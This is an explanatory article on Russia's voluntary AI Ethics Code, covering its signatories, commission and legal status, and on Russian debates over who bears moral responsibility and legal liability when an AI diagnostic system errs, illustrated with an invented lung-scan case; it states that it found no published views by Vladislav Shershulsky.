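# Vladislav Shershulsky on AI ethics and responsibility, and the Russian debate on both

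## What is known of Shershulsky's work, and the Russian code of AI ethics

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people should design, use and govern artificial intelligence. One of its central questions is who is responsible when an AI system makes a harmful decision, because the engineers who built it, the company that runs it and the employee who follows its advice may each have controlled only part of what happened. In Russia, much of the debate since 2021 has involved the AI Ethics Code, a voluntary code of conduct for civilian AI. Large technology companies, universities and research institutes first signed it in October of that year.

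Searches in Russian and English found no essay, article or talk on AI ethics by Vladislav Shershulsky (Владислав Шершульский, also spelled Shershulskiy), so his positions are unknown. They also didn't confirm his profession or employer. He is not listed among the Code's commission members on its official site, *AI Ethics Code*, among the 32 contributors named in the White Paper on AI ethics by Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues, or on the membership page of the *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. He could still have been involved in such work, since more than 90 experts took part in the White Paper alone.

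### Origins and first signatories

Russia's national AI strategy to 2030 and the federal project on artificial intelligence both provided for the Code, as the business daily Kommersant (2021) reported in a supplement published a month after the signing. The AI Alliance and the Analytical Center for the Government, a state research body, wrote the text. The Alliance was an industry association whose members included the bank Sberbank, the search company Yandex, the mobile operator MTS and the oil company Gazprom Neft. Sberbank had a special standing in the work because the government had already made it the company responsible for developing AI in Russia.

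Before the signing, the drafters took the text to the Civic Chamber, a consultative body, and to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. According to the notice of the second meeting on the *AI Ethics Code* site, the Code would solve the problem of distrust in AI. Kommersant printed a survey by the state pollster VCIOM and the organisation National Priorities in which 48% of Russians said they trusted AI and 42% said they did not. The newspaper gave the world average for trust as 28%, so Russians were, if anything, less wary than most. Their reservations were about letting AI make decisions. In medicine, 94% wanted AI to offer options and a human to choose among them, and only 3% would let it decide alone. For education, the figures were 92% and 5%.

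It is unclear whether a code of principles can change numbers like these. Rustam Tikhonov, a department director at the Ministry of Economic Development, told the newspaper that potential users needed to learn what AI can and cannot do and roughly how it works. The ministry was rewriting school and university programmes to teach this.

Deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko gave a different and better reason for having a code. A human official who makes a bad judgment harms the people he deals with, whereas an AI system is copied to a very large number of users, and any fault its developers build in recurs wherever it runs. He concluded that developers had to deal with ethical errors, above all discrimination, while designing a system.

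Until then only three Russian companies had written their own ethical rules for AI: Sberbank, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY. A first group of organisations signed the common Code in late October 2021 at a Moscow forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust", and eight more signed at the AI Journey conference in November, bringing the total to 25. The signatories included Sberbank, Yandex, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the telephone companies Rostelecom and MTS, the property-listings site CIAN, the Higher School of Economics and several technical universities. ABBYY was not on the list of 25 that Chernyshenko gave the newspaper. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, acknowledged that one attraction of signing was that companies could tell the public "we are the good ones".

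Signatories joined slowly at first and in batches, usually at industry conferences. The *AI Ethics Code* site records twenty new signatories at one event in 2022, fourteen at another and eleven at a third. The total passed 200 in 2023 and 400 in mid-2024. Then 423 organisations signed at one ceremony at a technology congress, roughly doubling the list. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) put the number at over 900, including more than 50 international companies, as well as federal and regional government bodies. By April 2026 the official site showed 1,294.

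These figures count signatures. They don't measure whether an organisation that joined in a group of 423 changed how it builds software, or by how much.

### Scope, contents and legal status

The Code is twelve pages long and has two parts. The first covers principles and conduct, and the second covers how organisations join the Code and implement it. Any organisation that actively uses AI can sign, even if it doesn't develop any. The Code applies only to civilian work, so it doesn't cover weapons or other military systems. At the launch forum, however, Alexander Osadchuk, then acting head of the Ministry of Defence's research directorate, called for "guaranteed control" over any development of "strong" AI, meaning a system able to think and make its own choices. Under the Code, the state should control strong AI, but signatories take on no duties regarding military projects.

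According to Kommersant, the first part of the code consists of eight principles. The leading one makes protecting people's interests and rights the main priority of AI development. Signatories agree to respect human autonomy and freedom of choice, preserve people's cognitive abilities, avoid discrimination, and assess a system's risks before using it, with a neutral third party in especially important cases. This protection covers each individual as well as groups. Krainov explained that engineers train AI systems to reduce average error, and a system with a very low average error can still treat a small group of people badly. He thought this unacceptable for a company with a monopoly, whose customers cannot go elsewhere, and believed the company should stop using such a system even if most users gain from it. The drafters added the clause on each individual with that case in mind.

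The second principle is a risk-based approach, in which the rules become stricter as the possible harm increases. A music recommender would need less scrutiny than a system that affects somebody's medical treatment. The method for measuring risk did not yet exist in 2021, and the drafters left it for later. The Code also covers data protection and the use of representative data from lawful sources. It places the development of AI above competition between companies, so a developer who finds a critical vulnerability should warn its rivals before the flaw spreads. Other clauses keep responsibility for outcomes with people and call for openness about what AI can do.

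The Code is what lawyers call soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but that no court will enforce. It is also self-regulation, because the industry helped write the norms and applies them to itself. The peer-reviewed article *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* similarly describes the whole Russian approach as one in which unenforceable principles prevail and industry puts them into practice.

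The code is formally voluntary, but Chernyshenko told Kommersant that the government would recommend to ministries, regional authorities, research organisations and state companies that all their AI projects conform to its ethical principles. The newspaper added that compliance might later become a criterion for state support. Neither point matters much to a private start-up with no government customers, but a state company would find a deputy prime minister's recommendation harder to ignore. This may explain some of the growth in signatures, although none of the published counts separates state bodies from other signatories.

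Chernyshenko described the Code as a supplement to legislation and technical standards, useful where strict rules were not yet possible. The government had adopted a plan for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024 and a programme of about 200 technical standards. It had also passed laws on experimental legal regimes, often called regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology for a limited time under relaxed rules.

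Kommersant counted 20 countries with documents comparable to the Russian Code and 35 large companies worldwide with codes of their own. UNESCO had just adopted a recommendation on AI ethics with 141 provisions. MGIMO's *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a report from the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats, describes the Russian Code and China's as among the first steps in codifying the subject. Andrey Neznamov, a lawyer who then ran Sberbank's work on AI regulation, thought the Russian text already contained all of UNESCO's main principles and had the advantage of a wider range of mechanisms for putting them into effect.

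### Ethics officers, the commission and the advisory council

Those mechanisms start inside each signatory, which has two months after joining to appoint an AI ethics officer or set up an internal ethics commission to consider difficult cases. The officer is an employee responsible for applying the Code there and, as Global Digital Forum explains, can also stand for the central commission. As an insider, the officer knows which systems the company is building but has a conflict of interest, because the company pays the officer's salary.

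The AI Alliance hosts the Commission for the Implementation of the Code, which sits above the officers. The Commission decides on applications to join, keeps a public register of signatories and collects examples of good and bad practice. Signatories may also seek voluntary certification that a system meets the Code's provisions. Kommersant's detailed account of these arrangements includes no fine or other penalty for a signatory that breaks the rules.

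Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, chairs the commission that oversees the Code. The *AI Ethics Code* site lists 23 members, including Krainov of Yandex, managers from the Skolkovo innovation fund and the mobile operator Beeline, a vice-president of the national lawyers' body, medical specialists and several university academics. Sberbank also signed the Code as a developer of AI and belongs to the alliance that drafted it. Neznamov is also editor-in-chief of the White Paper, both editors under him work at Sberbank, and Krainov is the scientific editor.

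Much of the commission's output comes from working groups. In 2025 it had six, on healthcare, education, justice, the assessment of humanitarian impact, the evaluation of the Code's implementation, and best practice; it has since added one on journalism. Its first recommendation, in 2023, dealt with self-driving cars and the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to steer a runaway vehicle away from several people and into one. That recommendation was followed by guidance on recommender systems and on digital replicas of people, declarations on generative AI and on the export of AI technology, and a separate ethics code for medicine. The 2024 White Paper covers 42 issues with practical cases.

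Members of the public can also send the commission questions or complaints, and it publishes answers to the more common ones. For example, it advises people using generative AI to check whatever the system produces and to look for the primary source. This advice is sensible and typical of the commission's work, which is mostly guidance.

A newer body, the advisory council, brings in what its founders call Russia's traditional religions. Of its 30 members, 22 also sit on the commission, and another is the commission's executive secretary. The remaining seven come from religious life. Five hold posts in Russian Orthodox institutions, several of them on the church's bioethics commission, and the other two are a rabbi and a mufti. The council's stated purpose is harmony between technical progress and the spiritual foundations of society. The commission's international counterpart, the International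 Expert Council, has 40 members from 23 countries and is preparing a document on how different cultures interpret the same ethical principles.

### Moral responsibility and legal liability

The Russian word *otvetstvennost* can mean either moral responsibility or legal liability, which English can distinguish. Moral responsibility means being rightly open to blame or praise for an outcome. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The ambiguity can remain in translation. *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm* (Kazantsev, 2025) is about legal liability, although its English title uses the broader word "responsibility".

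Liability and blame often coincide, but each can exist without the other. A car's owner may have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. Conversely, if a manager ignores a colleague's well-founded doubts about a system and by luck it harms no one, the manager deserves criticism but owes no one money.

Medical imaging shows how legal liability for an AI system's mistake can be separate from moral blame. Kommersant quoted a city official in 2021 as saying that Moscow's hospitals use computer vision to draw doctors' attention to possible abnormalities in X-rays, but leave the decision to the doctor. Suppose such a system fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist, who has come to rely on it, misses the tumour too. A court would ask who owed the patient a duty of care, whether they breached it, and whether the breach caused the harm. It could well order the hospital to pay. That would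 not settle whether the radiologist deserves blame, which depends on what she knew about the system's error rate, how many scans her employer expected her to read in an hour, and whether she had any real chance to notice the mistake.

A court can order only a person or an organisation to pay, and software is neither. Moral responsibility has no such procedural limit, which is partly why philosophers find it harder. Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, considers both what people can trust AI with and who is responsible for the decisions they have handed to it. One possible answer is distributed responsibility, in which the people who build, deploy and use a system share responsibility for its results. In the X-ray case, the radiologist would share responsibility with the developers who chose the training images and the managers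 who bought the product.

To answer for anything, these people would need transparency and human oversight. Transparency is disclosure that AI is in use, how it works and on what grounds it reached a result. Human oversight is a person's real ability to check, correct or stop the system. A radiologist with ten seconds for each image has only nominal oversight.

The Code belongs on the moral side of this division. A patient harmed by a signatory's system could not sue for a breach of the Code itself, and would have to rely on a duty under ordinary law, such as the law on medical care or defective products.

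## Who answers for AI decisions, and should law or voluntary codes decide?

Russian philosophers and lawyers have given several answers to these questions. Applying these answers to one invented case makes it easier to see where they disagree.

A regional health department orders a system that looks for tumours in lung CT scans. A software company builds it and trains it on the archive of one large hospital, which holds few scans of patients with scarred lungs. The company knows how often the system misses a tumour on average, but has never measured this for scarred lungs. The federal health regulator registers the product, and a district hospital becomes its owner. The system marks nothing on the scan of a patient there whose lungs are scarred from an old infection. The radiologist can see the scan but not why the system marked nothing, and he reports that her lungs are clear. Nine months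 later another doctor finds a tumour and sees that it was already visible on the first scan.

### Responsibility

Clause 3.2 of the *AI Ethics Code* forbids signatories to hand responsibility for a decision's consequences to an AI system. A person or a legal entity must always answer for them. According to Nezavisimaya gazeta (2024), Valery Zorkin, who chairs Russia's Constitutional Court, has similarly rejected any recognition of AI as a subject of rights on the human model, though he thinks robots need their own legal regime.

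Under clause 2.2, each party's responsibility depends on the damage, its role in the system's life cycle, and its possible and real influence over the harm. The Code's list of parties includes data providers, testers, operators and even people who write regulations, so it covers everyone in the invented case. But the Code has no method for weighing one party's influence against another's, and it only encourages signatories to settle who is responsible for what. The company could cite clause 2.2 to argue that the radiologist made the final decision, and the radiologist could cite it to reply that only the company knew what it hadn't tested.

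In *Distributed Moral Responsibility in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, Glukhovsky, Durnev and Chirva (2024) blame disputes like this one on the traditional idea of responsibility, which holds a person responsible for an outcome if he acted consciously, with aims of his own, and controlled what happened. Nobody in the invented case intended to miss a tumour, and nobody could trace how the system reached its result. Each person therefore has an excuse, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

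The three, who teach at ITMO University in St Petersburg, begin with the harm instead. They borrow this approach from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argued that many actions with little or no moral significance of their own can have a serious effect in combination. Writing code is one such action. They treat the people and the software as a single system. If that system harms somebody, they trace responsibility back from the victim to every participant equally, because the harm wouldn't have happened without their interaction. They don't divide moral responsibility into shares, so each person's responsibility stays the same however many people are involved. They want this to make people who work with AI more vigilant.

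This closes the gap, but the equality is hard to accept. The archivist who supplied the scans would be as responsible as the company that sold the system without testing it on scarred lungs, although only the company had a clear reason to run that test. Both helped cause the outcome, but someone can help cause an outcome without being at fault. Glukhovsky and colleagues count the software as an agent, meaning that it produces effects of its own, but they also hold that it can't be morally responsible because it has no consciousness or aims. It is hard to see how responsibility can then extend equally to every agent in the system. They do allow contracts or legislation to divide legal liability into shares.

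Kazantsev, a lawyer at the Chamber of Commerce and Industry, first rejects three simple solutions. He argues that a ban on AI would be as destructive as a ban on cars. Treating AI errors as force majeure, like a flood, would leave nobody liable and invite abuse. Making the AI system liable wouldn't work, since a court that suspended the system would be punishing the business that uses it.

He himself proposes a form of subsidiary liability, in which a court examines the possible culprits in a fixed order and asks whether each one caused the harm deliberately or by negligence. The court turns to liability without fault only if it can't establish that anyone was at fault. The order depends on the level and type of risk. The user comes first for low-risk AI, but the order is very different for AI that can endanger life or health.

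| Order | Party | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | The health department that ordered the system |
| 2 | Developer | The software company |
| 3 | Owner | The district hospital |
| 4 | Regulators | The agency that registered the product |
| 5 | Data provider | The hospital that supplied its archive |
| 6 | User | The radiologist |
| 7 | Third parties | Anyone else who affected the result, such as a hacker |

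The department might be at fault for ordering a system without asking for tests on different groups of patients. If not, the court would turn to the company, whose failure to run those tests looks like negligence. The patient could get her compensation from the company, and the court might never consider whether the radiologist was at fault.

Kazantsev doesn't defend each place in the order separately, and some are surprising. He agrees that liability should grow with control over the system, yet he puts the customer above the developer, who normally has more control. He also puts regulators two places above the doctor. His main concern is economic. He argues that nobody would buy such systems if owners always had to pay, and few people would build them if developers always had to.

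Trufanova, a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, argues that an AI system can't be responsible because it doesn't care about being wrong. In her example, an AI assistant calculates a 90% chance of saving a patient from sepsis if the surgeon amputates the whole leg, and a lower chance if he removes only the toes. The surgeon may still choose the toes, because he understands what losing the leg would do to the patient's life. He may be wrong and have to operate again, but either way he answers for the decision, however much the AI contributed to it. Her argument would still apply if the AI were more accurate.

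Trufanova accepts that developers and managers can share responsibility with the expert, but she worries that it will be spread so widely that nobody is responsible. She takes this warning from Floridi, in one of the papers that Glukhovsky and colleagues also build on.

Kazantsev asks only who should pay, so his answer is compatible with either view of who deserves blame. The philosophers disagree about how much responsibility the radiologist bears. Glukhovsky and colleagues think it unfair to put the whole responsibility on a person who can't always judge the system's output as an expert would. Trufanova thinks an expert who makes such a decision has to answer for it. The Code's test of real influence seems better than either position here. It would put most of the blame on the company, which could have discovered the problem and didn't look, and less on the radiologist.

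### Transparency

The radiologist relied largely on the company to learn about the system. Clause 6.1 of the Code encourages signatories to give users reliable information about a system's limitations and suitable uses. The company should therefore have told the hospital that it hadn't tested the system on scarred lungs.

Clause 2.5 encourages signatories to tell users that they are interacting with AI when this affects human rights or critical areas of life, and to let them end the interaction. This may not help the patient, because the user is the radiologist. A hospital could comply fully with the clause without telling the patient that AI had a part in her diagnosis.

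The Code's wording is also weaker on disclosure than on responsibility. A person "must" always answer for the consequences of AI, and signatories "should" supervise it, but the Code only encourages them to inform users. No clause covers the reasons for a particular result. Even the neutral risk assessment that the Code encourages for critical systems must protect the developer's trade secrets.

There may be a good reason for leaving out the grounds. According to Glukhovsky and two colleagues, nobody can follow how a system trained on a large amount of data arrives at a particular output. Developers understand the general principles but often can't explain an individual result, and the three believe that for some systems nobody will ever be able to. If so, requiring the grounds for every result would keep those systems out of hospitals, even if they found more tumours than doctors do.

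An explanation of one scan would have been less useful to the radiologist than knowing how often the system misses tumours in scarred lungs. The company could have measured that without understanding how the system works, by running it on enough scans with known diagnoses.

### Human oversight

Clause 3.1 of the Code calls for comprehensive human supervision, with the extent depending on the system's purpose. For instance, signatories should keep records of important human decisions or of how the system operates, and people should be able to cancel its significant decisions where this is reasonable. The district hospital easily meets this standard, because a qualified doctor looked at the scan and could have overruled the system, and his report shows that he didn't.

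Trufanova distinguishes between a decision that an expert makes with the help of AI and one that the AI makes and a person routinely approves. She thinks the AI should have only "an advisory vote". The hospital's records would look the same in both cases. The difference is whether the radiologist formed his own opinion of the scan, ideally before he saw the system's result.

A doctor's inability to see the system's reasons matters less when it raises a false alarm than when it misses something. If the system marks a harmless spot, he can examine the spot and reject the warning without knowing what caused it. If it marks nothing, he has no particular place to look, so he can catch a miss only by reading the entire scan as though the system didn't exist. He can provide real oversight this way without knowing the system's reasons, but the hospital then saves little of his time.

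Kazantsev describes the same difficulty with robotic taxis, where adding a driver would remove the economic reason for having the robot. He thinks AI should normally be a source of data for an expert, but that taxis, ship autopilots and microsurgery robots are exceptions that need new liability rules, because keeping a person in control would defeat their purpose. A diagnostic system remains a source of data as long as doctors have time to read the scans themselves. If the hospital uses it to double the number of scans each doctor must get through, the system in practice works more like the taxi, although a doctor still signs the report. More responsibility should then fall on whoever set the workload.

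The case is awkward for Trufanova too. She thinks people can mostly trust AI with narrow tasks such as searching for objects in large amounts of data. She cites the physicist Valery Rubakov, who said that scientists can no longer check all their computers' calculations and have to trust them. But she also holds that AI should never settle questions of life and death without an expert's final judgment. Finding a tumour on a scan is both a narrow search and a matter of life and death. She would presumably insist that a doctor make the final judgment, but a doctor who relies on the AI's search to decide where to look isn't judging independently of it.

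### The case for self-regulation and the objections to it

Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank defended self-regulation at the Russian Internet Governance Forum in 2021, while he was still working on the Code. According to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *World consensus essential for internet governance* (2021), he said thirty major AI developers had their own codes of ethics, meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. He called self-regulation and the development of ethical principles "the most reasonable approach" and wanted a universal Russian code that would be reasonable for everyone.

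Thirty codes show that companies are willing to write rules, but they are weak evidence that companies follow them. At the same session, Elza Ganeyeva of Microsoft stressed the need to check in each case how her company was applying its principles. Floridi has a stronger argument for beginning with ethics. As Trufanova summarises it, guidelines are useful before they have legal force because they prepare the way for legislation. On that view, it would be a mistake to stop at voluntary codes.

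Jan Kleijssen, then a director at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, had made the main objection at a Moscow conference in December 2020. According to the organisers' summary in MGIMO's *AI Global Dimension* (2021), he said that ethical standards for AI are not binding, so courts don't use them to protect people. If the company in the invented case hid the system's limitations, clause 6.1 would support only a complaint to the Code's commission.

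The Council had already set up a committee to prepare legal rules, and in May 2024 the Council adopted a convention on AI. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and Russia had left the Council two years earlier.

Neznamov now gives law a larger place. In the 2025 article, he and his co-authors, who also work at Sberbank, argue for combining legislation, ethics and technical standards. Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021) had already proposed a similar combination. Neznamov and his colleagues also report surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. Developers may have become more willing to accept rules, or the rules may have required little of them.

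An interview study offers some support for the less flattering explanation. Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology conducted 50 interviews with policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia for *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*. They found that large technology companies had strongly influenced Russia's AI policy and saw a chance to avoid oversight by getting concrete regulatory measures removed from it.

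Papyshev and Yarime call the outcome a regulatory gift from the government to the industry. The government was trying to protect the domestic IT sector from sanctions, and it believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public, so Papyshev and Yarime don't think the companies simply outmanoeuvred the officials. They see a danger of ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical language to look responsible without changing what it does.

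Interviews are good evidence of how the participants understood the policymaking, but they can't show how many companies later practised ethics washing, which the study treats as a possibility. The study was published in December 2022, before some of the laws that now apply to AI.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. *Governing AI through interaction* (2024), which draws six case studies from fifty interviews in Russia, is somewhat more favourable to voluntary principles. In its account, companies turn a principle such as transparency or human oversight into a plan and then run into events they didn't foresee. Their responses become routine, and the routines change how they understand the principle. An unenforceable code can therefore affect how people work. But a company may develop routines that suit itself, and the patient has no say in them.

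### Russian law in late 2026

The patient's main recourse would be the Civil Code. Under Article 1064, as Kazantsev explains, someone who has caused harm can avoid paying by proving that he was not at fault. But under Article 1079, the owner of a "source of increased danger" must pay whether or not he was at fault. The Supreme Court defines such a source as an activity that is more likely to cause harm because people can't fully control it. If a court put the diagnostic system in this category, the hospital could be liable even if it had done everything properly. Kazantsev thinks that some AI systems belong there and that simpler ones don't, so much would depend on how the court classified this one.

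Neznamov and colleagues describe several narrower laws that also applied to AI in Russia by mid-2025. Medical software can count as a medical product, in which case it must be registered with the federal health regulator. Registration can take up to 50 working days, not counting clinical trials. A July 2024 law requires companies that test AI in a regulatory sandbox to insure their liability for harm to life, health or property, and a commission examines the circumstances when harm occurs. A 2023 law requires websites that use recommender algorithms to say so and to publish a description of them. Neznamov and colleagues mention no similar duty to tell patients that AI helped to read their scans. Certification of AI systems is voluntary.

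On 8 July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed Russia's first federal law on AI. It is meant to give priority to developing domestic AI, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The law still needed the approval of the upper house and the president's signature. If it received both, it would take effect in September, except for some provisions that would take effect on 1 March 2027, according to Melnikova's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий. Что нужно знать* (2026). It is unclear whether the law has kept to that timetable.

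The law would not settle who answers for an AI system's mistakes, even if it were in force. It is a framework law, which sets out general concepts and principles. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists responsibility for harm among the matters the authorities will work out later.

The law may also be too narrow to cover the invented case. At its first reading the bill dealt with large foundation models, according to *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*. A model had to have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a system adjusts during training) and be usable for many different tasks. A system that only looks for lung tumours would fail the second condition and quite possibly the first. If the final text kept that definition, the patient would still depend on the Civil Code and the rules for medical products.
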